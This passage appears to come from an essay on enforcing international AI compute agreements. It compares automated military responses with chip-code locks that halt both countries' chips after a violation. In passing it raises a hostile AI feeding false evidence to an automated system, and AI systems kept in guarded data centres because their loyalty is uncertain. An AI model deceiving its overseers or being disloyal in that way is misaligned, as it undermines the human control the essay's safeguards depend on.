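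Automation looks attractive on these figures, but nobody can show that such a system would make only one mistake a century. A rival, a terrorist group or a hostile AI could feed it false evidence. It would also need to be far more trustworthy than the AI systems around it. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A keeps its AI systems in heavily guarded data centres during the 2030s because nobody can be sure of their loyalty. Governments would give AI the final say over nuclear weapons only once they were very certain it was safe, perhaps around 2040. Davidson's system would need similar power years earlier.

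Automating only the codes, the safer option described earlier, could also deal with a government's loss of nerve if an alarm stopped both countries' new chips until both governments agreed to restart them. The violator's project would then stay stopped without the wronged government having to order an attack.

If 90% of output depended on those chips, a three-day stop would cost about 0.7% of a year's output. Both countries could suffer six mistaken stops of this kind a year for the same expected loss as automated bombing that went wrong once a century on each side. Hospitals, food supply and other essential services would need to run on the protected stock.

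A violator that had disabled the locks could keep computing, and the other government would still have to decide whether to destroy the data centres. But it would have better evidence than a disagreement among experts, because chips running after their codes had expired would be almost as clear a warning as a missile on radar.
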